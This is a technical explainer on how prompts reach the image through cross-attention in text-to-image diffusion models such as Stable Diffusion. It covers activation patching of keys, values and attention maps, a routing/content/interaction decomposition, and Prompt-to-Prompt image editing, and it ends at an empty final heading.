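# Patching cross-attention keys, values and attention maps in text-to-image diffusion models

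## How does a prompt reach the image in a text-to-image diffusion model?

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written prompt into an image by gradually removing noise from a random array of numbers. In many of these models, including the early versions of Stable Diffusion (a family of openly released models), the prompt affects the image through cross-attention, which lets every position in the forming image draw on every word of the prompt. A cross-attention layer compares queries, which come from the image, with keys, which come from the text, to compute weights that set how strongly each position draws on each word. Values, which also come from the text, determine what each word contributes. Patching copies the keys, values or weights from one run of the model into a run on a different prompt. If the image then changes, the copied numbers helped cause the change.

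### Turning noise into an image

Stable Diffusion follows a design that *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced to save computation. A pretrained autoencoder compresses an image into a much smaller array, called the latent, and can expand it back into an image. The diffusion model works only on the latent. In the paper's text-to-image model, a 256 × 256 image becomes a latent of 32 × 32 positions with four numbers at each, 48 times fewer numbers than the pixels hold.

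During training, the procedure takes the latent z₀ of a real image and mixes it with random Gaussian noise ε:

zₜ = √ᾱₜ · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The number ᾱₜ is close to 1 when t is small and close to 0 at the largest t, where almost nothing of the image remains. The network receives zₜ, the step number t and the image's caption, and learns to predict ε.

Generation runs the other way. A random-number generator, started from an integer called the seed, supplies a latent of pure noise. At each step the network predicts the noise in the current latent, and a sampling rule uses that prediction, ε̂, to compute a slightly cleaner one. Hua, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention in Diffusion Model*, give the rule of DDIM, a widely used sampler, which amounts to two operations:

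ẑ₀ = (zₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ

zₜ₋₁ = √ᾱₜ₋₁ · ẑ₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁) · ε̂

At each step, the sampler estimates the finished latent, then adds back slightly less noise than it removed. Yi, Li and colleagues (2024), for instance, ran fifty such steps with Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*. After the last step, the autoencoder's decoder expands the latent into pixels. DDIM adds no new randomness during sampling, so the seed, prompt and settings determine the image. The older DDPM sampler draws new noise at every step, so repeating a run exactly also requires reproducing those draws.

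### From prompt to text embedding

Before the first step, a text encoder converts the prompt into a sequence of vectors called the text embedding. Early Stable Diffusion models use the text encoder of CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match images with their captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, describes how the encoder splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and brackets them with a start token, [SOS], and an end token, [EOS]. Padding fills the remaining positions up to a fixed length, 77 in Stable Diffusion. The encoder then produces one vector for each position, including the padding.

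Those vectors are not dictionary entries for single words. Inside the encoder the tokens exchange information through attention, under a causal mask: each position can read itself and the positions before it, and nothing after. In "a blue bird", the vector at "bird" can therefore carry "blue", whereas the vector at "blue" cannot carry "bird". Change the prompt to "a blue chair" and the vectors for [SOS], "a" and "blue" stay exactly as they were, while the vector for the noun changes, and with it everything after the noun. That includes the padding. As Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, point out, the encoder has no mask that would shut the padding positions off from the words, so they absorb information from the prompt as well. (The mask is a feature of CLIP. The 2021 model of Rombach and colleagues had an unmasked encoder,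 in which a word's vector can also reflect the words that follow it.)

Under the causal mask, [EOS] comes after the whole prompt and can draw on all of it, and CLIP's training treats its vector as the representation of the entire text. [SOS] comes first, so its vector is the same for every prompt and holds no information about any of them, but it still affects the image. When Yu and colleagues masked single vectors of the text embedding, the image kept its overall content unless they masked the [SOS] vector. Yi and colleagues averaged attention weights over 2,600 prompts and found that [SOS] received more than 0.9 of the total. They conclude that it mainly adjusts how much weight remains for the other tokens.

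### Inside a cross-attention layer

A U-Net predicts the noise by processing the latent at successively coarser resolutions and then working back up to the original one. According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), Stable Diffusion 1 adds the step number in the convolutional blocks and brings in the text through cross-attention. Rombach and colleagues placed attention at the 32 × 32, 16 × 16 and 8 × 8 resolutions of their text-to-image model.

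Each of these attention blocks also contains a self-attention layer, in which queries, keys and values all come from the image features. Self-attention moves information between image positions, so what a word adds at one position can spread to others in later layers. This is one reason a change to a single cross-attention layer may show up far from where it entered.

For cross-attention, let X be the image features at some layer, with one row for each of N positions, and let C be the text embedding, with one row for each of L tokens. Three learned matrices project them:

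Q = X·W_Q, K = C·W_K, V = C·W_V

The layer then computes the attention map M and the output:

M = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), output = MV

QKᵀ contains one score for each pair of image position and token. Dividing by √d, where d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, keeps the scores from growing with d. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each row by its sum, so the weights at each position add up to 1. Mᵢⱼ is the weight of token j's value vector at position i, and row i of MV is the corresponding weighted average of the value vectors.

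A layer does this in several heads in parallel, each with its own projections and its own map. It concatenates the heads' outputs, and a last learned matrix, the output projection, mixes them and returns them to the width of the image features. The layer adds the result to X. The right-hand column below gives the sizes at the finest resolution of Rombach and colleagues' text-to-image model, which has 320 channels and 8 heads there, assuming the heads divide the channels evenly.

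| Array | Comes from | Shape | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image features X | latent | N × channels | 1,024 × 320 |
| Text embedding C | prompt | L × text width | 77 × 1,280 |
| Queries Q, per head | X | N × d | 1,024 × 40 |
| Keys K, per head | C | L × d | 77 × 40 |
| Values V, per head | C | L × d | 77 × 40 |
| Attention map M, per head | Q and K | N × L | 1,024 × 77 |
| Output MV, per head | M and V | N × d | 1,024 × 40 |
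| Layer output, after joining and projecting | all heads | N × channels | 1,024 × 320 |

In an example with invented numbers, the prompt is "a blue bird" with CLIP's special tokens but no padding. For one head, at an image position where the bird is taking shape, the scaled scores are 5 for [SOS], 0 for "a", 1.5 for "blue", 2 for "bird" and 1 for [EOS]. The softmax turns them into weights of about 0.905, 0.006, 0.027, 0.045 and 0.017, and the head's output at this position is the sum of the tokens' value vectors multiplied by these weights. At a position in the sky, the query differs, and the score for "bird" might be 0 instead of 2. If the other scores stay the same, the weight of "bird" drops to about 0.006, a seventh of what it was, but its value vector doesn't change. The attention map thus determines where a token's contribution goes (its routing), and the value vector determines what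 the token contributes (its content). A large weight need not mean a large influence on the subject of the picture. [SOS] has the same value vector under every prompt, so whatever distinguishes a bird from a chair has to come through the other tokens, which have about a tenth of the weight here, or through a change in the weight of [SOS].

Each layer's keys and values stay constant throughout a sampling run because they are computed from the text embedding, which does not change. Rombach and colleagues considered letting the text encoder depend on the denoising step but decided against it because it would slow sampling. The queries are computed from the latent, which changes during the run, so the attention map changes too.

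This arrangement has lasted through several generations of models. SDXL (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) kept cross-attention in a U-Net three times larger and added a second text encoder. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX moved to joint attention, in which text and image tokens share a single softmax, so the text and image sides are less cleanly separated.

### Two predictions at every step

Samplers rarely use the network's prediction as it stands. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed running the network twice at each step, once with the condition (here, the prompt) and once without it, and exaggerating the difference:

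ε̃ = ε(zₜ, ∅) + s · (ε(zₜ, C) − ε(zₜ, ∅))

Here ∅ is the missing condition, in practice an empty prompt. One network can make both predictions because training drops the condition at random for some examples. With s = 1 the formula returns the conditional prediction, and larger values make the image follow the prompt more closely but reduce variety somewhat. (Ho and Salimans write the scale as 1 + w.) Guidance can improve image quality considerably. With a scale of 1.5, Rombach and colleagues cut their model's FID on a standard set of captioned photographs from 23.31 to 12.63. FID measures the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. They used a scale of 10 for their showcase samples.

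Classifier-free guidance complicates interventions on cross-attention. It runs every cross-attention layer twice per step, on different text embeddings, so an experimenter has to choose which pass to alter. It also multiplies any change in the conditional prediction by the guidance scale s before the sampler computes the next latent.

### Patching an activation

An activation is any intermediate array that a network computes on the way to its output. Activation patching, a technique that became popular in research on language models, tests what one of them causes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the usual procedure. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt and stores an activation (the donor run), then runs it on a second prompt and overwrites the same activation with the stored one (the recipient run). What counts is how far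 the output moves from what the second prompt gives without interference. With "The Louvre is in" as donor and "The Colosseum is in" as recipient, a patch that matters shifts probability from "Rome" to "Paris". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the shift as a fraction:

effect = (P_patched − P_recipient) / (P_donor − P_recipient)

where P is the probability of the donor's answer in each run. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 that it carried over the whole difference. An image has no single probability of this kind to read off, so experiments on diffusion models need some other measure of change.

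Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching traces only the difference between the donor and recipient prompts. Patching from "a blue chair" into "a blue bird" can show where the model handles the object, but will reveal little about where it handles the colour, since both prompts contain "blue".

Yi and colleagues patched the text embedding itself. In 1,000 pairs of prompts, they replaced the end-token embedding of prompt A with that of prompt B and left A's words in place. The images tended to match prompt B, especially in shape, but still showed some influence from A's words. This seems to conflict with a result of Yu and colleagues, who found that masking the word vectors changed the image strongly, while masking an equal number of padding vectors barely changed it. The two tests may measure different things, because masking removes information that neighbouring positions may still hold,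 while replacement inserts information that contradicts the rest of the prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching to ablation (overwriting an activation with zeros) partly because patching tends to leave the network in a more ordinary state.

Looking at attention maps gives weaker evidence than changing them. In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) add up Stable Diffusion's cross-attention maps to show which pixels go with which word. But the overlap between the map for "bird" and the bird in the image is only a correlation. The map may have put the bird there, or it may follow a shape that other parts of the network had already settled. Overwriting the map and checking whether the bird moves is an intervention that can tell these cases apart.

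The comparison works only if both runs start from the same seed. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) note in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* that two seeds give drastically different images even for the same prompt. With different seeds, an experimenter could not separate the effect of the patch from that of the starting noise, and a map copied from the donor would refer to positions where the recipient has something else. Unpatched images can still differ greatly with a shared seed. When Hertz and colleagues kept the seed of a "lemon cake" image and changed only the kind of cake in the prompt, the new image's structure hardly resembled the old one's. The patched image therefore needs to be compared with both the unpatched recipient and the donor, all generated from the same starting noise.

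## What exactly changes when a key, a value or a map is patched?

An experimenter can replace the numbers at several places in a cross-attention layer with those from another run, and patching each place tests something different. Below, Q, K, V and M come from the recipient run, and Q′, K′, V′ and M′ come from the donor run at the same layer, head and denoising step.

| Patch | Head output after the patch | What comes from the donor |
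|---|---|---|
| None | MV | nothing |
| Key patch | softmax(QK′ᵀ / √d) V | keys |
| Value patch | MV′ | values |
| Key-value patch | softmax(QK′ᵀ / √d) V′ | keys and values |
| Map patch | M′V | the joint result of queries and keys |
| Whole-output patch | M′V′ | the joint result of queries, keys and values |

Q here means the queries that the patched run computes at the layer. These differ from the queries of the unpatched recipient run if a patch at an earlier layer or step has already changed the image features. When patching maps, Hertz and colleagues overwrite each head's map separately and average over heads only for display.

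After a whole-output patch, the image features still depend partly on the recipient, because the layer adds its output to the features X that it received, and X comes from the recipient. The method in *Fewer Denoising Steps or Cheaper Per-Step Inference* (2025) uses a similar patch to save computation. It caches the output of the cross-attention layers at one denoising step and reuses it at all later steps, so the donor is the same run at an earlier step.

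### The donor's keys do not give the donor's map

A map depends on queries and keys together. A key patch replaces the keys and leaves the recipient's queries in place, so the result is a third map, which neither run had. Take one image position and two tokens, with invented queries and keys that are single numbers (d = 1):

| | Query | Keys | Scores | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 1 | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 | 0.12 and 0.88 |
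| Donor | −1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and −1 | 0.73 and 0.27 |
| Recipient after key patch | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.27 and 0.73 |

The donor gives the first token a weight of 0.73 and the second 0.27. The recipient starts with a weight of 0.88 on the second token, and the key patch lowers it by 0.15, to 0.73. Using the donor's query as well would lower it by another 0.46, to the donor's 0.27. Changing the query first would divide the drop differently. A map patch would copy the donor's two weights directly.

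The donor's queries matter because they depend on the state of the donor's image. *Training-Free Sketch-Guided Diffusion with Latent Optimization* (2024) points out that when the prompt is fixed, the noisy latent entirely determines the cross-attention maps. If two runs use the same prompt but different seeds, their keys are identical, so a key patch does nothing, but a map patch brings in the layout of the donor's image. A large effect from a map patch is therefore not by itself evidence about the keys or the prompt.

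If both runs start from the same seed and text enters the network only through cross-attention, a key patch and a map patch are equivalent only at the first cross-attention layer of the first step. That layer receives the same image features in both runs, so the queries are equal (Q = Q′) and a key patch produces exactly the donor's map. The layer then adds different text information to the features in each run, so the queries start to diverge from the next layer on.

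Changing one token's key also changes the weights of all the others, since each row of the map has to sum to 1. In the "a blue bird" example from the previous section, a new key that lowers the score of "bird" from 2 to 0 also raises the weight of [SOS] from 0.905 to 0.942. Changing one token's value, however, leaves the contributions of the other tokens unchanged. The output changes by that token's weight times the change in its value vector.

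How much a key patch does depends on the values too. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, derive the effect of small changes in attention. If the key of token j moves by a small vector δk and everything else stays fixed, the output o at an image position with query q changes by approximately

mⱼ · (vⱼ − o) · (q·δk) / √d

where mⱼ is the token's weight and vⱼ its value vector. The change is small if the token had little weight to begin with, if the query does not respond to the direction in which the key moved, or if the token's value is close to the average that the position was already receiving. A key patch with no visible effect may mean only that the tokens whose weights changed had similar values.

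### A value patch changes later maps

A value patch leaves the attention map M unchanged at the patched layer, because the formula for M does not contain V. It changes the head output by M(V′ − V). The layer adds that output to the image features, and the next cross-attention layer computes its queries from them, so its map changes even if nothing is patched there. The altered features also change the noise prediction and therefore the latent, so every map at the following denoising step can change as well.

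Elhage and colleagues (2021) describe three ways one attention head in a language model can affect a later one: through its queries, its keys or its values. In a standard U-Net, a cross-attention layer can affect later cross-attention layers only through their queries, because their keys and values are computed directly from the text embedding. So if patching a value at one layer changes a later cross-attention map, the change came through the image features. The self-attention layers in between can be affected through all three.

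Patashnik, Garibi and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Object-level Shape Variations with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, ran patches of this kind in Stable Diffusion. They generated the first few of fifty steps with one prompt, such as "Two puppies on grass", and then computed the values from the same prompt with "flowers" in place of "puppies", while the keys still came from the original. The resulting image showed flowers in the layout of the puppy picture, with a black flower where the black puppy had been. Taking both keys and values from the new prompt preserved the layout less well. They show only a few examples, but in these the images kept the puppy layout even though the model recomputed the attention maps at every layer and step, using the old keys and image features that increasingly showed flowers. Patashnik and colleagues read the results as support for the intuition that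 values control an object's shape and appearance, but warn that the components are "not fully disentangled".

To change the values while keeping every map fixed, an experimenter has to store the recipient's maps from an unpatched run and write them back in during the patched run. Each layer then computes MV′ with the original M. A map patch in the opposite direction gives the same product. For two runs A and B, writing A's map into run B combines A's map with B's values, and so does writing B's values into run A, as long as A's queries have not yet changed. The two experiments differ outside this product, because the image features and all unpatched layers belong to prompt B in the first and to prompt A in the second.

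### What an experimenter has to store

A layer's keys and values are the same at every denoising step, so a key or value patch only requires computing the keys or values once for each donor prompt, without generating the donor image.

Software for fast generation already uses this. *StreamDiffusion* (2023), a system for interactive use, modifies the U-Net to store its keys and values and recompute them only when the user changes the prompt. *Nucleus-Image* (2026), a transformer model, is designed to have the same property. Its text tokens produce keys and values but no queries, and the step number does not affect them, so everything computed from the text depends only on the encoder's output.

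Patching maps requires a full donor run, because each step has its own maps. The editing method in *Zero-shot Image-to-Image Translation* (2023) first reconstructs the original image and collects a set of reference maps at every step. Storing these maps takes far more memory than storing keys. In the previous section's example, a 320-channel layer, the keys of all eight heads amount to 24,640 numbers per prompt. The maps amount to 630,784 numbers per step, or about 31.5 million over fifty steps, which is 1,280 times as many as the keys. Hertz and colleagues avoid storing the maps by running the two prompts side by side in one batch and copying each map across as soon as the model has computed it.

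Because the text embedding is fixed, patching both keys and values at a layer is also equivalent to giving that layer the donor prompt's embedding. The layer uses the recipient's text embedding C only to compute K = C·W_K and V = C·W_V. If it receives the donor's embedding C′ instead, it computes K′ = C′·W_K and V′ = C′·W_V, which are exactly the arrays that the patch writes in. This gives experimenters a useful check on their code, since patching every layer at every step from the same seed should turn the recipient run into the donor run, provided that text has no other way into the network.

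Patching only the keys or only the values has no such counterpart among ordinary prompts. It is equivalent to computing the layer's keys from one prompt's embedding and its values from another's, whereas in normal use both come from the same prompt.

Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) used both forms of the intervention in *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* to find the layers that determine the lettering in an image, such as the words on a sign. In SDXL and DeepFloyd IF (a U-Net model that works directly on pixels), they gave single layers the embedding of the target prompt. In Stable Diffusion 3, each block modifies the text tokens before passing them on, so deeper layers never receive the encoder's original output, and the original embedding would be an unfamiliar input to them. For this model, they ran the target prompt, cached the text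 keys and values that each layer computed, and used them to overwrite those in the run being patched.

DeepFloyd IF differs from the standard layer in another way. Its text embedding stays fixed, but each layer joins keys and values from the image to those from the text, and one softmax covers them all. Imagen, which Hertz and colleagues used, also has layers of this kind, and they intervened only on the text-token part of the map. If the text weights come from the donor and the image weights from the recipient, a row of the patched map need not sum to 1 unless the experimenter rescales it, a problem that does not arise in pure cross-attention.

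### Queries with keys, values with outputs

The difference between patching a map and patching values follows from how a head's computation factorises. Let W_O be the part of the output projection that belongs to one head. That head then adds the following to the image features:

softmax(X·W_Q·W_Kᵀ·Cᵀ / √d) · C·W_V·W_O

The four weight matrices appear only in two products. W_Q·W_Kᵀ compares image features with text vectors and, through the softmax, determines the map. W_V·W_O converts text vectors into additions to the image features. Elhage and colleagues introduced this factorisation for language models and call the two parts the query-key circuit and the output-value circuit. Bae, Jo and colleagues write out the same factorisation for the cross-attention of a U-Net in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026). Because W_V·W_O stays fixed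 during denoising, they can analyse it without generating any images.

A map patch replaces the result of the query-key part, and a value patch replaces the text that goes into the output-value part. The two are independent in that, once a token's weight at a position is set, what the token adds there depends only on its own vector. If "blue" has the same weight at two positions, it adds the same thing to both, whatever the picture contains there.

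Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which they run a model once, record all its attention patterns, and run it again with those patterns frozen. In the attention-only language models they study, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens. Similarly, in a diffusion model, the output of a single cross-attention layer with M frozen is linear in C, so the midpoint between two text embeddings gives the midpoint between their outputs. The U-Net as a whole remains nonlinear because its convolutional blocks and normalisation steps are nonlinear.

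The two circuits have independent weights but could still use the same information. Both take the same text embedding as input, and the formula allows a key to reflect what kind of object a word names. Experiments are needed to determine whether routing and content use different information.

### Splitting a change into routing, content and interaction

If the runs have different maps and different values, the difference between their head outputs breaks up exactly. Write M′ = M + (M′ − M) and V′ = V + (V′ − V), multiply out M′V′, and subtract MV:

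M′V′ − MV = (M′ − M)V + M(V′ − V) + (M′ − M)(V′ − V)

The first term, routing, is the change from patching the map alone, and the second, content, is the change from patching the values alone. The third, their interaction, is the change in weights applied to the change in values, so it appears only if both change.

A small example has two tokens and two image positions, and each token's value is a single number. Run A, the recipient, has values 0 and 2, with map rows (0.9, 0.1) at the first position and (0.5, 0.5) at the second. Run B, the donor, has values 0 and 5, with map rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.2).

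| | First position | Second position |
|---|---|---|
| A's map, A's values (no patch) | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| B's map, A's values (map patch) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| A's map, B's values (value patch) | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| B's map, B's values (whole-output patch) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Routing | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Content | +0.3 | +1.5 |
| Interaction | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| Total change | +1.8 | 0 |

The change of prompt raises the second token's value from 2 to 5 and lowers its weight at the second position from 0.5 to 0.2. These effects cancel, so both runs have an output of 1.0 at that position, and comparing only the outputs would miss them. A map patch lowers the output to 0.4 and a value patch raises it to 2.5. The usual fractional measure for activation patching is undefined at this position because its denominator is zero.

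At the first position, the share of the difference that the map explains depends on which run is the recipient. With A as recipient, patching the map produces 33 per cent of the total change and patching the values 17 per cent. The remaining 50 per cent appears only when both are patched. With B as recipient, patching in A's map lowers the output from 2.0 to 0.5, which is 83 per cent of the way to A's output of 0.2. Patching in A's values lowers it to 0.8, or 67 per cent of the way. The map's share changes because the 0.3 difference in weights is multiplied by the recipient's value, which is 2 in A and 5 in B.

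Averaging the two directions gives a symmetric version:

M′V′ − MV = (M′ − M)(V + V′)/2 + (M + M′)/2 · (V′ − V)

At the first position this assigns 1.05 to routing and 0.75 to content. The shares now add up, but only because the formula gives half of the interaction to each. That hides the interaction, so the three-term version is more informative.

The same algebra applies to key patches when M′ is replaced with M* = softmax(QK′ᵀ / √d), the map that the recipient's queries form with the donor's keys. It then splits the effect of a key-value patch into the effects of the new keys, the new values, and their interaction. A whole-output patch differs from a key-value patch by (M′ − M*)V′, which is the contribution of the donor's queries.

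All of this is exact for one head at one layer. The output projection is linear, so the split still holds after multiplying by W_O and summing over heads, but not generally after the next nonlinear operation. As a crude example, suppose that operation outputs the amount by which a number exceeds 1, and 0 otherwise. At the first position, the outputs 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 all become 0, and only the whole-output patch, at 2.0, gives a nonzero result. Patching the map or the values alone therefore has no effect after this operation, although patching both does. At the second position, the value patch alone gives 1.5 and the whole-output patch gives 0.

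Many such operations lie between one cross-attention layer and the finished image, and they are repeated over dozens of steps. The changes that a map patch and a value patch each make to the image therefore need not add up, even approximately, to the difference between the two original images. The interaction in the image has to be measured by running all four combinations of maps and values, because it can't be calculated from the formula.

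### Adding the same vector to every token

Some differences between keys do not matter at all. Suppose that every text key at a layer moves by the same vector a. The score of token j at image position i becomes

qᵢ·(kⱼ + a) / √d = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d + qᵢ·a / √d

Adding the same vector a to every key adds qᵢ·a / √d to each score in row i. This term depends on the position but not on the token, so after exponentiation, every entry in the row has the same extra factor, exp(qᵢ·a / √d). The softmax then divides each entry by the row's sum, which has the same factor, so the factor cancels. The attention map and the layer's output don't change.

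If instead every value moves by the same vector b, the output at position i becomes

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ(vⱼ + b) = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼvⱼ + b·Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼvⱼ + b

because the weights in each row sum to 1. Every position receives exactly b in addition to what it received before, whatever the map looks like. In run A of the example, adding 3 to both values raises the outputs from 0.2 and 1.0 to 3.2 and 4.0.

Meral and colleagues state both results for pure cross-attention as part of a theorem, but the first is older. *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) observes that the bias of a key projection, a learned vector that some models add to every key, "can always be disabled without any consequence". *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) mentions that standard software relies on the underlying property of the softmax when it subtracts the largest score from every score before exponentiating,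 to avoid overflow.

Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, tested the result on trained language models by replacing the biases with random numbers between −5 and 5. Random key biases changed the final internal activations by at most about 0.0001, a difference they attributed to rounding errors in the softmax. A sentiment classifier's accuracy stayed at 0.9644 with random key biases but fell to 0.4908 with random value biases.

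The result holds only if the shift is applied to the keys as they enter the attention formula. Many newer models first normalise each key, rescaling it to a standard size. A vector added before that step moves different keys by different amounts, so it no longer cancels exactly. Meral and colleagues tested this in Wan2.1, a video generator with cross-attention and normalised keys. Constant vectors added throughout the model had reproduced the gains of a version fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. A constant added only to the input of the keys recovered none of the gain on a human-preference score, which is close to what the theorem predicts.

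The size of K′ − K is therefore a poor guide to what a key patch will do, because part of the difference may be common to all tokens, and that part has no effect on the map. Subtracting the average change over tokens from each token's change leaves the part that can affect the map. The common part of a value change does affect the output, but it adds the same vector at every position, so it gives no information about where any word goes. It also drops out of the interaction term, because the rows of M′ − M sum to zero.

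In a CLIP-based model, however, the keys of two prompts never differ only by a shift common to all tokens, because the key of [SOS] stays the same while the others change. If all the other keys in the "a blue bird" example shifted by one vector that raised their scores by 1, their weights relative to one another would stay the same, but their combined weight would grow from 0.095 to 0.222, and the weight of [SOS] would fall by the same amount. In joint attention, shifting all the text keys also changes how much weight the text receives, because the keys of the image tokens stay the same.

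## How does replacing attention maps edit an image?

Rewording a prompt is a poor way to edit an image because it usually changes the whole composition, even with the seed fixed. To preserve the composition, Prompt-to-Prompt (Hertz et al., 2022) runs the old and new prompts side by side and copies attention maps from the old prompt's run into the new one's. It needs no training or hand-drawn mask. Hertz and colleagues developed it on Imagen, Google's text-to-image model, and later showed results on Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion.

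### Two runs from one seed

Both runs start from the same noise. At each denoising step t, the program does four things:

1. It runs the network on the source latent with the source prompt, which gives the next source latent and the attention maps M_src.
2. It runs the network on the edited latent with the edited prompt, to get the maps M_edit that this prompt produces without interference.
3. It combines the two sets of maps into M̂ = Edit(M_src, M_edit, t).
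4. It runs the network on the edited latent again, overwrites the maps with M̂, and keeps the values of the edited prompt. This gives the next edited latent.

If the edit function returns M_src unchanged, every cross-attention layer of the edited run computes M_src·V_edit. This patches the attention maps from the source run (the donor) into the edited run (the recipient) at every cross-attention layer, over a chosen span of steps.

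Hertz and colleagues point out that a program can skip the extra pass in item 2 by applying the edit function inside the network as each layer computes its map. The result is the same if M̂ is just M_src. If M̂ keeps parts of M_edit, the results can differ slightly, because the shortcut's patches at earlier layers change the queries used to compute M_edit at later layers.

Hertz and colleagues patched only Imagen's base model, which produces a 64 × 64 image, and not the two models that enlarge it, because the base model mostly determines the composition. The base model's attention maps are coarser than its image. One cell of a 16 × 16 map covers a block of 4 × 4 pixels, which Hertz and colleagues say limits how precise an edit can be. The method also cannot move an object to a different place, because it copies the source layout.

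### Swapping a word

When the user replaces one word with another, for example "a big red bicycle" with "a big red car", the edit function is

M̂ = M_src if t ≥ τ

M̂ = M_edit if t < τ

The step number t counts down during generation, so the patch covers the early steps and stops when t falls below the cut-off τ. In a fifty-step run, setting τ = 41 patches steps 50 to 41, the first 20 per cent. The edited run then uses its own maps, but computes them from a latent already shaped by the ten patched steps. Hertz and colleagues also suggest using different cut-offs for different tokens.

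If the old and new words split into different numbers of tokens, their map columns don't line up, so Hertz and colleagues duplicate or average columns as necessary. Copying one token's column at full strength to two new tokens doubles the word's total attention weight, and averaging two columns into one halves it, so an experimenter who wants to hold routing fixed has to rescale the columns.

The best-known demonstration starts from an image of a lemon cake. When the prompt is changed to "pumpkin cake" and the source maps are kept, the model generates a pumpkin cake of the same shape in the same setting, and the lemons in the top left corner become pumpkins. Presumably the map for "lemon" also put weight on those positions, which now receive the value of "pumpkin". Even with "pasta cake", the cake keeps its form, but it consists of layers of pasta with tomato sauce on top. Without the patch,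 the same seeds and prompts produce images that lose the original composition.

In a further series, Hertz and colleagues varied the cut-off, patching the maps in anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent of the steps. They started from a photo of a cat riding on a bicycle and changed "bicycle" to "car" in the prompt. Without the patch, the picture had little to do with the original. Patching more steps brought it closer, and with all steps patched, the model drew a bicycle instead of the requested car. The copied maps must have brought the bicycle back, because the word "bicycle" supplied no values at any point in that run and the same seed without the patch gave an unrelated picture. This result doesn't show whether the outline alone was responsible or whether the maps hold more than location.

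### Adding a phrase

If the user adds words, as in changing "a castle" to "children drawing of a castle", the two prompts have different lengths and the program has to work out which token corresponds to which. An alignment function A takes the index j of a token in the edited prompt and returns the index of the matching token in the source prompt, or None if there is no match. The patched map is then

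M̂ᵢⱼ = (M_edit)ᵢⱼ if A(j) = None

M̂ᵢⱼ = (M_src)ᵢ,A(j) otherwise

Words from the original prompt keep their attention weights from the original run at every image position, and new words get the weights computed in the edited run. A cut-off τ can also limit this patch to the early steps. Hertz and colleagues used the patch for local changes, such as turning a car at the side of a street into a crushed car, and for global ones, such as adding snow or turning a waterfall picture into a painting in a particular style.

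Each row of M̂ combines weights from two different softmaxes, and the formula doesn't rescale them. Suppose the source prompt is "a bird" and the edited prompt is "a blue bird", without padding. Every source token has a match, so the copied weights at each position already sum to 1. If "blue" has a weight of 0.027 in the edited run, as in the earlier example, the patched row sums to 1.027. The new word increases the total weight at that position, whereas in an ordinary run it would take weight from the other tokens.

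The value for "castle" can change when "children drawing of" comes before it, even if the token is aligned with "castle" in the original prompt. The patch gives the token its attention weights from the original prompt but keeps its new value. The drawing style can therefore reach the image through "castle" as well as through the added words, and we can't tell from a successful edit which tokens contributed the style.

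Hertz and colleagues generated a photo of a butterfly on a flower, then changed the flower to bread, a violin, a computer and other things, copying only the attention-map column for "butterfly" from the source run. The butterfly kept its form and appearance while everything around it changed. The value for "butterfly" came from the new prompt each time, but the prompts name no colour or wing pattern. The maps, alone or together with the shared seed, therefore seem to have carried over some details of this particular butterfly.

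### Turning a word up or down

The third edit leaves the prompt as it is and changes how strongly one word counts, for instance to make "a fluffy red ball" more or less fluffy. For the chosen token j*, the program multiplies the map column by a number c between −2 and 2:

M̂ᵢⱼ = c · (M_src)ᵢⱼ if j = j*

M̂ᵢⱼ = (M_src)ᵢⱼ otherwise

This looks like a change of routing. But what the token adds at position i is its weight times its value vector, and

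(c · Mᵢⱼ*) · vⱼ* = Mᵢⱼ* · (c · vⱼ*)

Multiplying a token's column in the attention map by c has the same effect as multiplying the token's value by c and leaving the map alone. Every head's output is the same at every position, so the finished image is the same too. Re-weighting therefore can't separate routing from content. As the formula stands, it is equivalent to scaling the value with the maps frozen, because all the weights come from the unmodified source run and the edited image cannot change them.

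A real change of routing has to keep each row's sum at 1. In the "a blue bird" example, doubling the weight of "bird" from 0.045 to 0.090 raises the row's sum to 1.045. Dividing the row by that sum gives "bird" a weight of 0.086 and lowers [SOS] from 0.905 to 0.866. Adding log 2 to the score of "bird" before the softmax has the same result. This is no longer equivalent to changing one value vector, because all the other tokens lose weight. The difference is clearest when c is negative, since a softmax can't produce a negative weight but the sign of a value vector is easy to reverse.

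Hertz and colleagues used re-weighting to vary the amount of blossom on a tree and the fluffiness of a toy rabbit. It worked less cleanly in Stable Diffusion than in Imagen. In one picture, reducing the weight on "night" changed the time of day but also turned the dark sky into trees. They suspect the text encoder is the cause, because Imagen uses T5, a model trained only on text, and Stable Diffusion uses CLIP. They didn't test this, and the two systems differ in many other ways.

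### Pictures first, measurements later

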